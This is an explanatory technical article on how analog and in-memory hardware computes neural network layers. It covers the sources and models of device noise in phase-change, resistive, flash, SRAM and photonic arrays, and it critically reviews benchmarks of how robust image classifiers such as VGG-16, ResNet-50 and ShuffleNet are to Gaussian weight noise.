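# Noise during inference in deep neural networks, and the reliability of analog and in-memory hardware

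## How analog memory computes a neural network layer

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. It multiplies by stored numbers called weights, which developers set beforehand by training the network on examples. A digital chip does this arithmetic with exact digits, while an analog chip uses physical quantities such as voltages, currents or the strength of a light beam. Analog computation can save a lot of energy, but these quantities fluctuate and no component takes exactly its intended value. These disturbances are called noise, and enough of it makes a network give wrong answers to inputs it would handle correctly on a digital chip.

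An early measurement of lost accuracy came from a chip that computes with light. In *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits*, Shen, Harris and colleagues (2016) trained a small two-layer network on a conventional computer to tell four vowels apart, using recordings of 90 speakers. They then loaded it onto an optical processor by setting 48 phase shifters, components that delay light by an adjustable amount. The network correctly identified 165 of 180 test vowels (91.7%) in a digital simulation, but only 138 (76.7%) on the chip in the best-calibrated of three runs. The other two runs exceeded 70%. Most of the error came from imprecise phase settings and noise in the light detectors. *Noisy Machines* (Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues, 2020) cites the drop as an example of a loss that would be unacceptable in most applications.

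Light-based hardware has improved since. Bandyopadhyay, Sludds and colleagues (2022), in *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training*, trained the 132 settings of a newer chip on the chip itself. It scored 92.7% on a vowel task, the same as a digital model with as many weights. *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) reports that by 2025 the company Lightmatter had a photonic processor running the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT with an accuracy close to that of electronic chips. So the 15-point drop came from one small chip running weights that nobody had adapted to it. Most analog hardware for neural networks is electronic, though, and stores its weights in memory cells.

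### Layers, and the cost of moving weights

A network consists of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers x₁, x₂, … (the activations) and computes weighted sums of them:

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects input j to output i. The layer usually adds a constant to each sum and then applies an activation function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The results are the activations passed to the next layer. Without a nonlinear function between them, a stack of layers would amount to a single matrix multiplication. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image, can be computed the same way. Engineers flatten each filter into a list of weights, combine the lists into a matrix, and multiply the image patch at each position by that matrix.

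During training, an algorithm repeatedly changes the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples. Inference is the use of the trained network on new inputs, without further learning. Nearly all the arithmetic of inference goes into the weighted sums, but on a digital chip other parts of the process use more resources than the arithmetic does.

An ordinary processor keeps the weights in separate memory and must fetch them before multiplying. For an Nvidia A100, a graphics chip common in data centers, *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists 104.88 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each byte read from main memory and 0.70 picojoules for each 16-bit matrix operation. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, and using it once requires two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so fetching it takes about 210 picojoules and using it takes 1.4, a ratio of 150. For the newer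 H100, the figures in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) give a ratio of about 180. A 2014 table reproduced in Sze's *Data Movement Dominates Energy Consumption* already gave a ratio of about 140, with 640 picojoules for reading a 32-bit number from memory and 4.6 for a multiply-add.

Processors can save energy by fetching a weight once and using it for many inputs. They can do little of this when generating text for a single user, because the chip fetches the model's weights from memory again for every token, or word fragment. Based on the A100's energy figures, a model with 8 billion weights needs about 1.7 joules per token to fetch them and about 0.01 joules for the useful arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the efficiency of such models as mainly a problem of data movement.

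Analog in-memory computing keeps the weights in memory and does the multiplication there, so they don't have to be moved to a processor. *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues, 2023) cites a projection that one design for a complete chip of this kind would be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as an Nvidia A100 GPU.

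### The path through a crossbar

The central circuit is the crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell has a conductance G (the reciprocal of its electrical resistance) that engineers can set to a range of values. A phase-change memory (PCM) cell, for example, conducts well where its material is crystalline and poorly where it is amorphous, so its conductance depends on the mix of the two.

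Before inference, a programming circuit writes the weights into the cells. In the scheme of Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, the largest absolute weight in a layer maps to the highest conductance that the cells can reliably hold, and the others scale in proportion:

G = W × G_max / W_max

Because conductance cannot be negative, circuits usually represent each weight with a differential pair of cells and subtract one cell's current from the other's, which gives an effective conductance of G⁺ − G⁻. The first cell stores a positive weight and the second stores the magnitude of a negative weight, with the unused cell left near zero. Each weight therefore needs at least two cells, and the conductance of either cell can be wrong.

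When an input arrives, digital-to-analog converters turn the activations into voltages, one for each row of the grid. (Some designs keep the voltage constant and vary the length of the pulse.) Each cell then multiplies by Ohm's law: the current through it equals its conductance times the voltage across it. All the cells in a column feed the same wire, and by Kirchhoff's current law their currents add up. The current at the foot of column i is

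Iᵢ = Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ Vⱼ

which is the layer's weighted sum in electrical form. Every column produces its sum at once. An array of 512 by 512 weights, the size that Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, simulated, performs 262,144 multiplications and the matching additions in one step. Language models can use the same circuit. In *ROMER* (2026) the arrays hold the weights and can also hold the keys and values, the stored record of earlier text that attention layers multiply with each new token.

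Analog-to-digital converters then turn the column currents back into digital values. Like the digital-to-analog converters at the input, they have a limited range and a limited number of levels. In the simulation by Rasch and colleagues, each converter has 255 levels. Before the input conversion, the activations are divided by a single scaling factor for the whole array so that they fit the input range. If the factor is too small, large activations are all clipped to the same maximum value, and if it is too large, most activations fall into a few levels near zero. The output can also saturate, which happens when a column receives ten inputs at full strength on ten cells at maximum weight. Finally, a digital scale and offset for each column convert the reading into the units that the network uses.

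The remaining steps of the layer usually happen in digital circuits, although some designs compute the activation function in analog form. One of these steps matters a great deal for noise. Batch normalization, which many image networks apply just before the activation function, keeps the outputs of each layer in a steady range. During training it subtracts from each output the mean of that output over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. It then applies a scale a and a shift b that the network learns. At inference there may be only one input and so no batch to average over. The network then uses a mean μ and a standard deviation s that it stored during training:

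z = a (y − μ) / s + b

(In practice a tiny constant keeps the divisor away from zero.) The stored mean and deviation describe the outputs of the exact weights, but the analog outputs can have a different mean and deviation. Suppose μ = 2, s = 1, a = 1 and b = 0. An output of 2.5 becomes 0.5. If every conductance in the array has fallen by 10%, the output is 2.25 and becomes 0.25, so normalization turns a 10% error into a 50% error. The stored statistics are easy to correct because they are digital numbers. Before Rasch and colleagues measured how well ordinarily trained networks performed on their simulated chip, they let the statistics readjust to the analog outputs over 1,000 batches of data, without changing the weights.

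### A two-by-two example

The example layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the larger output decides between class A and class B. The converters represent an input of 1 as 0.2 volts, and the cells represent a weight of 1 as a conductance of 25 microsiemens. The disturbed conductances below are values the cells might actually hold.

| Connection | Weight | Intended conductance (µS) | Disturbed conductance (µS) | Weight in effect |
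|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to A | 0.80 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 0.76 |
| Input 2 to A | −0.40 | 10.0 (negative cell) | 10.75 (negative cell) | −0.43 |
| Input 1 to B | 0.30 | 7.5 | 8.25 | 0.33 |
| Input 2 to B | 0.50 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 0.52 |

Inputs of 1 and 0.5 are applied as 0.2 and 0.1 volts. With the intended conductances, the pair of columns for A delivers 20 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.1 = 3 microamperes, and the pair for B delivers 7.5 × 0.2 + 12.5 × 0.1 = 2.75 microamperes. A current of 5 microamperes represents an output of 1, so the outputs are 0.60 and 0.55, and the answer is A. The disturbed conductances change each weight by at most 0.04, but the currents become 2.725 and 2.95 microamperes and the outputs 0.545 and 0.59, so the answer changes to B.

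The same disturbed cells don't change the answer for the inputs 1 and 0. The outputs shift from 0.80 and 0.30 to 0.76 and 0.33, so A still wins easily. Whether an error changes the answer depends on its size relative to the margin between the classes. If each weight has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two outputs has an error with standard deviation σ √(2(x₁² + x₂²)). For σ = 0.03 and the first input, this is 0.047, against a margin of 0.05. If the error is bell-shaped (Gaussian), the answer flips about one time in seven. For the second input, the margin is nearly twelve standard deviations, so the answer practically never flips. A real network repeats this over thousands of outputs and dozens of layers, with the errors of each layer feeding into the next.

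### What does and does not count as noise

Rounding also makes weights inexact, but repeatably. Rounding to one decimal place turns 0.34 into 0.3 on every run and every chip, so developers can test the rounded network before they ship it. Because analog errors are random, Joshi and colleagues doubted that the established methods of training networks for low-precision digital chips would work unchanged for analog hardware. The two kinds of error can still be similar in size. In simulations by Rasch and colleagues, the error in a PCM array's outputs was about 15% of the correct result, roughly what rounding to 4 bits would cause.

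Some analog errors repeat on a given chip. A cell written with the wrong conductance keeps that error until it is rewritten, so one chip may misclassify the same image every time while another chip loaded with the same network gets it right. The error still counts as noise because nobody can know it before writing the cell. Other errors change from one reading to the next, for physical reasons that the next section explains.

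Developers also add noise on purpose during training to stop a network from memorizing its examples. They normally switch it off afterwards, and the network runs with the weights that training produced. An analog chip never runs with exactly those weights, and Joshi and colleagues considered this the harder problem.

In an adversarial input, an attacker chooses small changes to an image or text to cause an error, whereas hardware noise has no target. Chosen changes can have a much larger effect than random ones of the same size. In a sum of 512 inputs with weights of size 1, random errors of size e mostly cancel and typically add up to about 23e, since the square root of 512 is about 23. An attacker who chooses the sign of every error can make them add up to 512e. A network that tolerates hardware noise may therefore still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

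### Why "5% noise" has no fixed meaning

Papers usually state the noise level as the standard deviation of the noise, expressed as a percentage of some reference value, but they use different references. In the two-by-two example, the same noise (σ = 0.03) is 6.8% of the standard deviation of the four weights, 3.75% of the largest weight and 2.5% of the full range from −0.40 to 0.80.

For real layers, the gap is wider. Joshi and colleagues divide by the largest absolute weight. Zhou and colleagues divide by the spread in their theoretical analysis, but in their retraining experiments they divide by the full range from the lowest to the highest allowed weight. Both groups clip the weights, setting any weight beyond a limit to that limit. For several of their networks, the limit is twice the spread on either side of zero, so the largest weight is twice the spread and the full range is four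 times the spread.

| "5% noise" relative to | Noise in spreads | Noise power (variance), first row = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| the spread of the weights | 0.05 | 1 |
| the maximum weight, clipped at two spreads | about 0.10 | 4 |
| the full range, clipped at two spreads | about 0.20 | 16 |

The last two figures are approximate because clipping narrows the spread slightly, by about 4% for bell-shaped weights. A result at 5% of the range is comparable to one at 10% of the maximum.

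The clipping limit also matters. Joshi and colleagues clipped a larger network, ResNet-34, at 2.5 spreads, which makes 5% of its maximum weight 0.125 spreads. Without clipping, a single outlier can set the scale for a whole layer. If the largest weight lies ten spreads from zero, 5% of the maximum is half a spread, which is larger than most of the layer's smaller weights. The same percentage can therefore represent very different amounts of noise, even in two papers that both divide by the maximum.

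## Where the noise in analog hardware comes from

Engineers handle an analog error differently depending on how long it lasts. They can measure a lasting error and correct for it, and they can average away a brief one, but averaging does not reduce an error that never changes. The table sorts the main sources of error by how long the error lasts. Engineers can predict systematic errors from the input, the layout or the elapsed time.

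| Source | How long an error lasts | Random or systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Programming error | Until the next rewrite | Random, different in every cell |
| Stuck cells | Permanently | Random positions |
| Drift | Grows over seconds to years | A shared trend plus random differences between cells |
| Temperature | As long as the temperature itself | Mostly a shared trend |
| 1/f and telegraph noise | Nanoseconds to days | Random |
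| Thermal noise, output noise | One read | Random |
| Converter rounding and clipping | One input | Systematic |
| Voltage drop along wires | One input | Systematic |

### One formula for a noisy multiplication

Rasch and colleagues combine these errors in a model of a crossbar made of PCM cells. They express weights and inputs as fractions of their maximum, from −1 to 1, so one full-strength input on one maximum weight adds 1 to the output. The analog output of column i is

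yᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ(t) + σ_w ξᵢⱼ) xⱼ + Δyᵢ + σ_out ξᵢ

Here xⱼ is input j after the input converter has scaled and rounded it. wᵢⱼ(t) is the cell's actual weight at time t after writing, including the programming error, the drift and the slow part of the read noise. Each ξ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the simulation draws new ones for every multiplication. The factor σ_w sets the size of the fast read noise and depends on the weight. Δyᵢ is the error from voltage drop along the wires. The last term is the output noise, with σ_out = 0.04, about half a step of the output converter. The converter then rounds yᵢ and clips it at −10 and 10.

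### Errors that remain after writing

A programming circuit writes a cell by trial and error. It sends a pulse, reads the conductance, and repeats this until the reading is close enough to the target. Some error remains because the circuit accepts any value within its tolerance and because read noise blurs every check. For a target conductance g, Rasch and colleagues describe the programming error as bell-shaped, with the standard deviation

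σ_P(g) = c₀ + c₁ (g / g_max) + c₂ (g / g_max)²

where g_max is the highest conductance in use. The constants c₀ = 0.263, c₁ = 1.965 and c₂ = −1.173 microsiemens come from a fit to measurements of PCM cells.

For a cell set to 12.5 microsiemens, half of a 25-microsiemens maximum, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.26 + 0.98 − 0.29 = 0.95 microsiemens, or 3.8% of the maximum. Joshi and colleagues had measured a median standard deviation of 0.94 microsiemens across 11 levels, each written to 10,000 cells.

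For a cell with a target conductance of 12.5 microsiemens, the error is 7.6% of the target. For a target of 2.5 microsiemens, the error falls to 0.45 microsiemens, but that is 18% of the target. Small weights therefore have larger relative errors than large weights, even though their absolute errors are smaller.

Some cells never reach their target conductance. In the chip that Joshi and colleagues used, programming failed on 0.9% of the cells meant to have a nonzero conductance. A defective cell may stay at the maximum, at zero or somewhere in between. If a cell that should hold 0 sticks at 25 microsiemens, the error is about 26 times the programming error of a typical cell. This helps explain why stuck cells reduced accuracy more than ordinary variation or drift did in the simulations in *NeuroSim V1.5* (2025).

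### Drift and temperature

The amorphous part of a PCM cell slowly settles into a more stable structure, and its conductance falls as it does so. The model uses a power law:

g(t) = g_P ((t + t₀) / t₀)^(−ν)

Here g_P is the conductance at the end of programming, t is the time since then, and ν is the drift exponent. The constant t₀ = 20 seconds is the time allowed for programming, so t + t₀ is the time since programming began.

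Joshi and colleagues found an average exponent of about 0.06. Between 25 and 1,000 seconds after writing, the conductance therefore falls by a fifth (40^(−0.06) = 0.80). This was enough to reduce one of their image classifiers to guessing when they did not correct for it. Each further 13% loss takes ten times as long as the one before, and after a day the cell holds 61% of its 25-second conductance.

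A digital circuit can correct for the part of this fall in conductance that all cells share. It runs known inputs through the array right after programming and again later, then scales up all outputs by the ratio of the two results. Because every output is scaled by the same factor, differences between cells remain. In the model of Rasch and colleagues, cells at half the maximum conductance have drift exponents with a mean of 0.049 and a standard deviation of 0.008. After a day, cells with exponents one standard deviation above and below the mean keep 62% and 71% of their conductance, respectively. At a tenth of the maximum, the exponents vary more, and the same comparison gives 50% and 73%.

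Heat increases the conductance. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, measured an activation energy of 0.29 electronvolts for conduction in a very thin amorphous film. Under the standard formula for how conductance depends on temperature, this means that a rise from 25 to 35 °C increases the conductance by about 44%. For complete cells of the group's new design, which have a second conducting layer, the activation energy averaged close to 0.10 electronvolts, so the same rise increases the conductance by about 13%. If all cells warm up together, a shared correction can remove much of the error, but not all of it, because cells in different states respond by different amounts.

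### Noise at every read

Even a cell that has just reached its target gives slightly different currents from one read to the next. The random motion of electrons causes thermal noise, which adds an independent error to each read. In telegraph noise, the current jumps between two or more levels when a defect in the material captures or releases an electron. Many such defects switching at different rates together produce 1/f noise, whose power is inversely proportional to frequency, so slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones.

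For a PCM cell with target conductance g, Rasch and colleagues give the read noise at time t a standard deviation of

σ_read(t) = g Q(g) √(ln((t + T) / 2T))

where T is the duration of one read, 250 nanoseconds, and ln is the natural logarithm. The relative strength of the noise is Q(g) = 0.0088 (g / g_max)^(−0.65), with an upper limit of 0.2. At half of the 25-microsiemens maximum, the formula gives 0.73 microsiemens after 25 seconds and 0.88 after a day. The noise grows with time because slower fluctuations have had time to move the conductance away from the value that the programming circuit last checked.

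Most of this noise hardly changes while a chip processes a batch of images. Rasch and colleagues therefore draw it once for each test and hold it fixed, as if it were a second programming error. For the fast part, they assume that about 100 read durations pass between two multiplications, which gives σ_w ≈ 0.0175 √|w|. A cell at half the maximum conductance then has a fast read noise of 0.31 microsiemens, less than half the slow part.

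Because the exponent (−0.65) is negative, relative noise is larger in cells with low conductance. Luquin, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing*, found the same pattern in current traces from PCM cells, where cells with higher conductance had more absolute noise but less noise relative to their signal. *Compact and Energy-Efficient Memristive Spiking Neuromorphic Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Tasks* (2026) uses a power law of this form for telegraph noise in hafnium oxide memory cells.

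### Errors from the circuits around the cells

The wires of a crossbar have some resistance, about 0.35 ohms between neighbouring cells in the model of Rasch and colleagues. When current flows, some voltage is lost along the wire, so cells far from the circuit that holds the voltage steady contribute too little. The loss depends on which other inputs are active and on the conductances of the cells that receive them. In an extreme case, a column's weights rise in order from −1 to 1 and every row receives the same input. The positive and negative contributions should sum to zero, but they sit at different distances from the end of the wire, so the output can be far from zero.

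Luquin and colleagues simulated a column of 512 cells in circuit-level detail, following the currents nanosecond by nanosecond as inputs switched on and off. Without any PCM noise, the outputs had an error of 2.54% of their spread. A simplified model with voltage drop as the only circuit fault already gave 2.31%. Read noise in the cells contributed an error of about the same size. The combined error was less than double, as expected if the two sources are independent, since two independent errors of equal size add up to about 1.4 times one of them.

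Voltage drop is fully predictable if the weights and inputs are known, but it isn't easy to remove, because a fixed correction for each column can compensate only for the average loss and not for the part that changes with every input. Luquin and colleagues found that training with random noise prepared text classifiers less well for voltage drop than for read noise. Rasch and colleagues rated their networks as reasonably robust to voltage drop, but noted that their faster approximation, which uses average currents, can underestimate the effect about fivefold when inputs are small.

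Output converters round and clip, and each can also have its own gain and offset, which the column's digital scale and offset correct. Some designs store every weight relative to a common reference conductance and subtract the reference current from all columns. Karfakis and Gupta (2026) point out in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* that noise in the reference then adds the same error to every output. These errors don't cancel when a later layer adds up many outputs.

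One can use these formulas to estimate how much error each random source adds inside an array. Rasch and colleagues test their model on a 512 by 512 array of weights with a bell-shaped distribution, using evenly spread inputs. For this array, 25 seconds after writing, the estimated programming error is 10% of a typical output, the slow read noise 8%, the fast read noise 3% and the output noise 1%. Together they come to 13%, close to the full model's 15%. The largest errors are not necessarily the most harmful, because in the group's tests of whole networks, imprecision at the inputs and outputs of the arrays reduced accuracy more than imprecision in the weights did.

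### How the memory technologies compare

All the formulas above describe PCM, which Le Gallo and colleagues call arguably the most mature of the resistive memories. They don't consider any single technology the best, because each has its own weakness.

Drift is the weak point of PCM, but recent cells drift much less. Syed and colleagues placed a thin layer of carbon next to the phase-change material. Current can flow through the carbon instead of the amorphous region, so changes in that region have less effect. The median drift exponent across 64 cells was 0.006, a tenth of what Joshi and colleagues measured in 2020. At that rate, a cell loses about 5% of its conductance between 25 seconds and one day, instead of 39%. The signal-to-read-noise ratio was four times that of conventional cells. Matrix multiplications on the chip reached an effective precision of more than 5 bits, meaning their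 errors were no larger than those from rounding to 5 bits. Comparable systems typically reach 3 to 4 bits. However, the array had only 80 cells, so the result includes little of the voltage drop that full-length wires would cause.

Resistive RAM stores a weight in a conducting filament that voltage pulses widen, narrow or change in composition. Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*, built an array of 32 such cells and programmed their conductances with a standard deviation below 0.1 microsiemens, roughly a tenth of the PCM figure for a similar range of conductances. Ten minutes later the standard deviation was 0.6 microsiemens for every target conductance, because defects in the material keep moving after the last pulse. After an hour the conductances had also fallen by 0.7 microsiemens on average. Read noise in similar cells is only 0.2 to 2% of the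 target conductance. Karfakis and Gupta simulated both this memory and an earlier type of PCM, and estimated that the stored weights had an effective precision of about 4 bits one day after writing.

Flash memory holds charge on an isolated gate inside a transistor, and the charge controls how much current the transistor lets through. As charge leaks away, the cell's current rises, the opposite of drift in PCM. The current depends exponentially on the charge in the range analog designers prefer, so a small leak can change a weight by a large factor. In *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026) followed flash cells for 60 days at room temperature and separated the average change from the random differences between cells. They then simulated image classifiers with weights that changed in the same way.

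One of them, VGG-10, had an accuracy of 93.7% before any leakage. After 60 days, its accuracy was only 59.6% even when the group updated the stored means and deviations of its batch normalization. Accuracy reached 91.4% when they also adjusted the read voltage to cancel the average change. A larger network with 100 classes fell from 82.1% to 45.9% with the batch normalization update alone, and to 78.3% with both corrections. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from the shared, systematic part of the leakage, which is easy to correct.

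Static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside ordinary processors, avoids programming error and drift because it stores weights as exact bits. The addition is analog: each bit connects or disconnects a small capacitor, the inputs arrive as voltages, and the charge that settles on a shared wire represents the sum. The capacitors are never exactly equal. The chip in *A 28nm 1.80Mb/mm2 Digital/Analog Hybrid SRAM-CIM Macro Using 2D-Weighted Capacitor Array* (2025) has capacitors of 48 attofarads (billionths of a billionth of a farad), with a calculated mismatch of 2.96%. This error varies randomly from capacitor to capacitor but stays fixed for the life of the chip. In circuit simulations of another design, *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026), thermal noise was negligible and capacitor mismatch reduced an image classifier's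 accuracy by 0.5%.

These errors are small, and Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* that most practical in-memory designs now use SRAM. But SRAM is less dense than PCM or resistive RAM, so designers usually load one part of a network after another into the same arrays. This brings back some of the data movement that in-memory computing is meant to avoid.

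Photonic arrays multiply by dimming light. *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues, 2026) analyses a class of designs in which modulators imprint both the weights and the inputs on the light afresh at every step, so no stored conductance can drift. Noise in these designs comes from the laser, the optical amplifiers and the detectors, and neighbouring wavelengths leak into each other. Recent experiments with such hardware measured a resolution of 3.5 to 4.5 bits, with the lower values at higher speeds. In *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026), a photonic crossbar sorted flowers by species with 93.3% accuracy at up to 30 billion symbols per second on each of four wavelengths, but 83.3% at 60 billion.

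### What lower noise costs

The simplest way to reduce read noise is to read several times and average. If the reads have independent errors with standard deviation σ_r, the error that remains after n reads is

σ = √(σ_P² + σ_r² / n)

Averaging n reads divides the fast read noise by the square root of n but doesn't change the programming error σ_P. For example, the PCM cell at half of its maximum conductance has a programming error of 0.95 microsiemens and fast read noise of 0.31 microsiemens. The total error is 1.00 microsiemens for one read and 0.96 for the average of 16. Averaging 16 reads takes about 16 times the reading time and energy, and reduces the error by less than 5%. It also doesn't remove the slow part of 1/f noise, which is nearly the same in all 16 reads.

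Spreading each weight over several cells works better, because the circuit programs each cell separately and the errors partly cancel. Using four pairs of cells per weight instead of one halves both the programming error and the read noise, but takes four times the cell area. Joshi and colleagues mention that using several cells per weight also requires more energy and supporting circuits.

Writing weights more precisely takes more time rather than more chip area. The resistive cells of Falcone and colleagues needed 11 pulses on average to come within 2% of their target and 89 to come within 0.2%. The extra pulses made the programming error about ten times smaller, but much of that improvement disappeared within ten minutes as the cells relaxed. A chip that keeps its weights for months benefits more from a more stable material than from more precise programming.

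The time allowed for the multiplication also affects the error. In the circuit of Luquin and colleagues, larger inputs are sent as longer pulses, up to 127 nanoseconds, and the chip uses power throughout. Compressing the same inputs into 22 nanoseconds raised the error about sevenfold. Splitting each input into two short pulses, one for its upper bits and one for its lower bits, and giving the first eight times the weight also took 22 nanoseconds, but raised the error of the digital output by a factor of only 2.6.

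Converters often limit precision in practice. According to Rojkov and colleagues, a converter's energy doubles with every extra bit at low precision and quadruples once thermal noise is the limiting factor. It quadruples because each extra bit requires halving the noise, which takes four times the capacitance, the same square-root relationship as in averaging. Going from 4 to 8 bits therefore multiplies a converter's energy by 16 if it doubles with each bit and by 256 if it quadruples. The energy of digital multiplication grows only with the square of the number of bits, so the same increase in precision multiplies it by 4. Rojkov and colleagues conclude that analog in-memory computing is largely restricted to precisions of up to 8 bits.

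Chip area also limits converters. Karfakis and Gupta point out that many chips use one converter range for a whole array, even though the columns have different outputs, because giving each column its own range would require reference circuits about as large as the converter.

Light-based hardware has a similar trade-off between precision and energy efficiency. Morison and colleagues calculated the most efficient design they could find for each precision, using components available today. These designs would perform 3.9 trillion operations per joule at 2 bits, 2.5 trillion at 3 bits and 1.4 trillion at 4 bits. Above 4 bits, the light needs a second stage of amplification, and noise from the amplifiers then limits the precision.

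## VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ShuffleNet with Gaussian noise on their weights

Reducing noise takes more energy, time or chip area, so designers want to know how much noise a network can tolerate. They can measure this in software by adding random numbers to a trained network's weights and counting how many test images it still classifies correctly. Fagbohungbe and Qian (2020), in *Benchmarking Inference Performance of Deep Learning Models on Analog Devices*, tested popular image classifiers this way and found that their tolerance for noise differed greatly.

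### Noise on every weight

Fagbohungbe and Qian add an independent Gaussian error with a mean of zero to each weight. Within a layer, the standard deviation of the error is a fixed share η of the spread (the standard deviation) of that layer's weights:

σ_noise = η σ_w

The paper calls η the noise power, but it is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to that of the weights, so noise at η = 10% has 1% of the variance of the weights. Noise levels below are relative to the standard deviation of the weights unless stated otherwise.

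A noise level of 10% is realistic for phase-change memory. In the model of Rasch and colleagues, 25 seconds after a cell is written to half of its maximum conductance, its programming error and slow read noise together come to about 10% of the weights' spread, if developers clip the weights at twice that spread. The software test leaves out drift, voltage drop and the converters.

The pair tested three networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. VGG-16 is a plain stack of 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers, with 138 million weights. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights and uses shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. ShuffleNet V2, a network for phones and other small devices, has 2.3 million weights. The table gives their accuracy with noise on all weights at once.

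| Network | No noise | 1% noise | 2% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 93% | 92% | 89% | 69% | 24% |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 89% | 12% | 6% | 1% | 1% |

These look like top-5 scores, which count an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses. Fagbohungbe and Qian took their ImageNet networks from the Tensorpack software library and give ResNet-50 a baseline of 93.15%. Tensorpack's *Training code of 4 variants of ResNet on ImageNet* lists a top-5 error of 6.85% for this network, which is exactly 100% minus that baseline, and a top-1 error of 23.61%. The baselines of three other ResNets match their listed top-5 errors just as exactly. The *Model Zoo* of another library, MMClassification, lists a top-5 accuracy of 90.49% and a top-1 accuracy of 71.62% for VGG-16. If the noisy scores are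 top-5 scores too, noise may harm VGG-16 more than its steady 90% suggests, because the right category can slip from first to third place without changing the score.

Fagbohungbe and Qian attribute the differences to the number of weights. They argue that a large network spreads what it has learned over more weights, so errors in individual weights do less harm. The order of the three networks fits this explanation, but 74% of VGG-16's weights are in its first fully connected layer. Its convolutional layers have 14.7 million weights, compared with about 23.5 million in ResNet-50, and they tolerated the same noise without visible loss. The networks also differ in depth, in how their layers connect, and in batch normalization, which ResNet-50 and ShuffleNet use throughout and this version of VGG-16 does not use.

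ShuffleNet's result at 1% is also surprising because rounding weights to 8 bits causes errors of about the same size, and digital chips routinely run networks with 8-bit weights. If the 256 levels cover four spreads on either side of zero, they are 0.031 spreads apart, and the rounding error has a standard deviation of 0.009 spreads, or 0.9%. Even a small network should not lose nearly all of its accuracy to an error of this size, so the failure may come from something other than the weights that multiply the inputs.

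### Noise on one layer at a time

To compare individual layers, Fagbohungbe and Qian added noise to the first layer only, measured the accuracy over several random draws, and then did the same for each of the other layers. They used noise levels from 1% to 100%. For each layer i they calculated the normalized accuracy, which is the accuracy with noise divided by the accuracy without noise:

Aᵢ = aᵢ / a₀

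In the test on all weights, normalized accuracy is 24/93, or 26%, for ResNet-50 at 10% noise and 12/89, or 13%, for ShuffleNet at 1% noise. Dividing by the baseline makes it easier to compare networks that start from different accuracies, but the result includes correct guesses made by chance. A network with a baseline of 92% on ten classes has a normalized accuracy of 11% when it guesses at random, so some later work uses chance-corrected accuracy instead.

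To describe a whole network with one number, the pair averaged the normalized accuracy over its N layers:

A_avg = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N) / N

Suppose a four-layer network has a baseline accuracy of 90%, and its accuracy is 63% with noise in the first layer, 81% with noise in the second, and 90% with noise in either the third or the fourth. Dividing each by the baseline gives normalized accuracies of 70%, 90%, 100% and 100%, which average 90%.

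VGG-16 again did best. Its average accuracy did not fall for noise of up to 40%, and it fell by only 1% at 60% noise and 4% at 100% noise, where the random errors are as large as the weights. In ResNet-50 and the other networks, early layers were generally more sensitive than late ones, but the results for individual layers were erratic, and a different random seed gave a very different pattern. Adding noise to the first layer, then the first two, then the first three and so on reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 towards zero, and stronger noise did so after fewer layers.

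A narrower version of ShuffleNet, with 1.4 million weights instead of 2.3 million, lost more accuracy than the wider one at most noise levels. Both versions have the same number of layers and the same design, so this comparison is better evidence for the value of extra weights than the one with VGG-16.

### Does depth protect a network?

The layer averages of the ResNets improved with depth. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 lost less accuracy than ResNet-34, which lost less than ResNet-18. The order was the same for ResNet-56, ResNet-32 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Fagbohungbe and Qian concluded that deeper networks are generally more robust.

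But the layer average favours deep networks because each measurement disturbs only one layer. That is one of 41 layers in ResNet-18 and one of 107 in ResNet-50, counting each batch normalization step as a layer. On an analog chip, all the layers that run on crossbars are noisy at the same time.

In a simple model where each noisy layer multiplies the accuracy by the same factor r, the layer average is r, while the normalized accuracy with noise in all N layers is r to the power of N.

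| Hypothetical network | Layers | Normalized accuracy, all layers noisy | Layer average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 41 | 50% | 98.3% |
| Deep, equally robust | 107 | 50% | 99.4% |
| Deep, less robust | 107 | 30% | 98.9% |

The deep network would do worse than the shallow one on a chip, yet it has the better layer average. Real layers differ in sensitivity, but the average still favors deeper networks. This bias may also have helped ResNet-50-SE, a 139-layer variant that scored better than ResNet-50 in the one-layer test.

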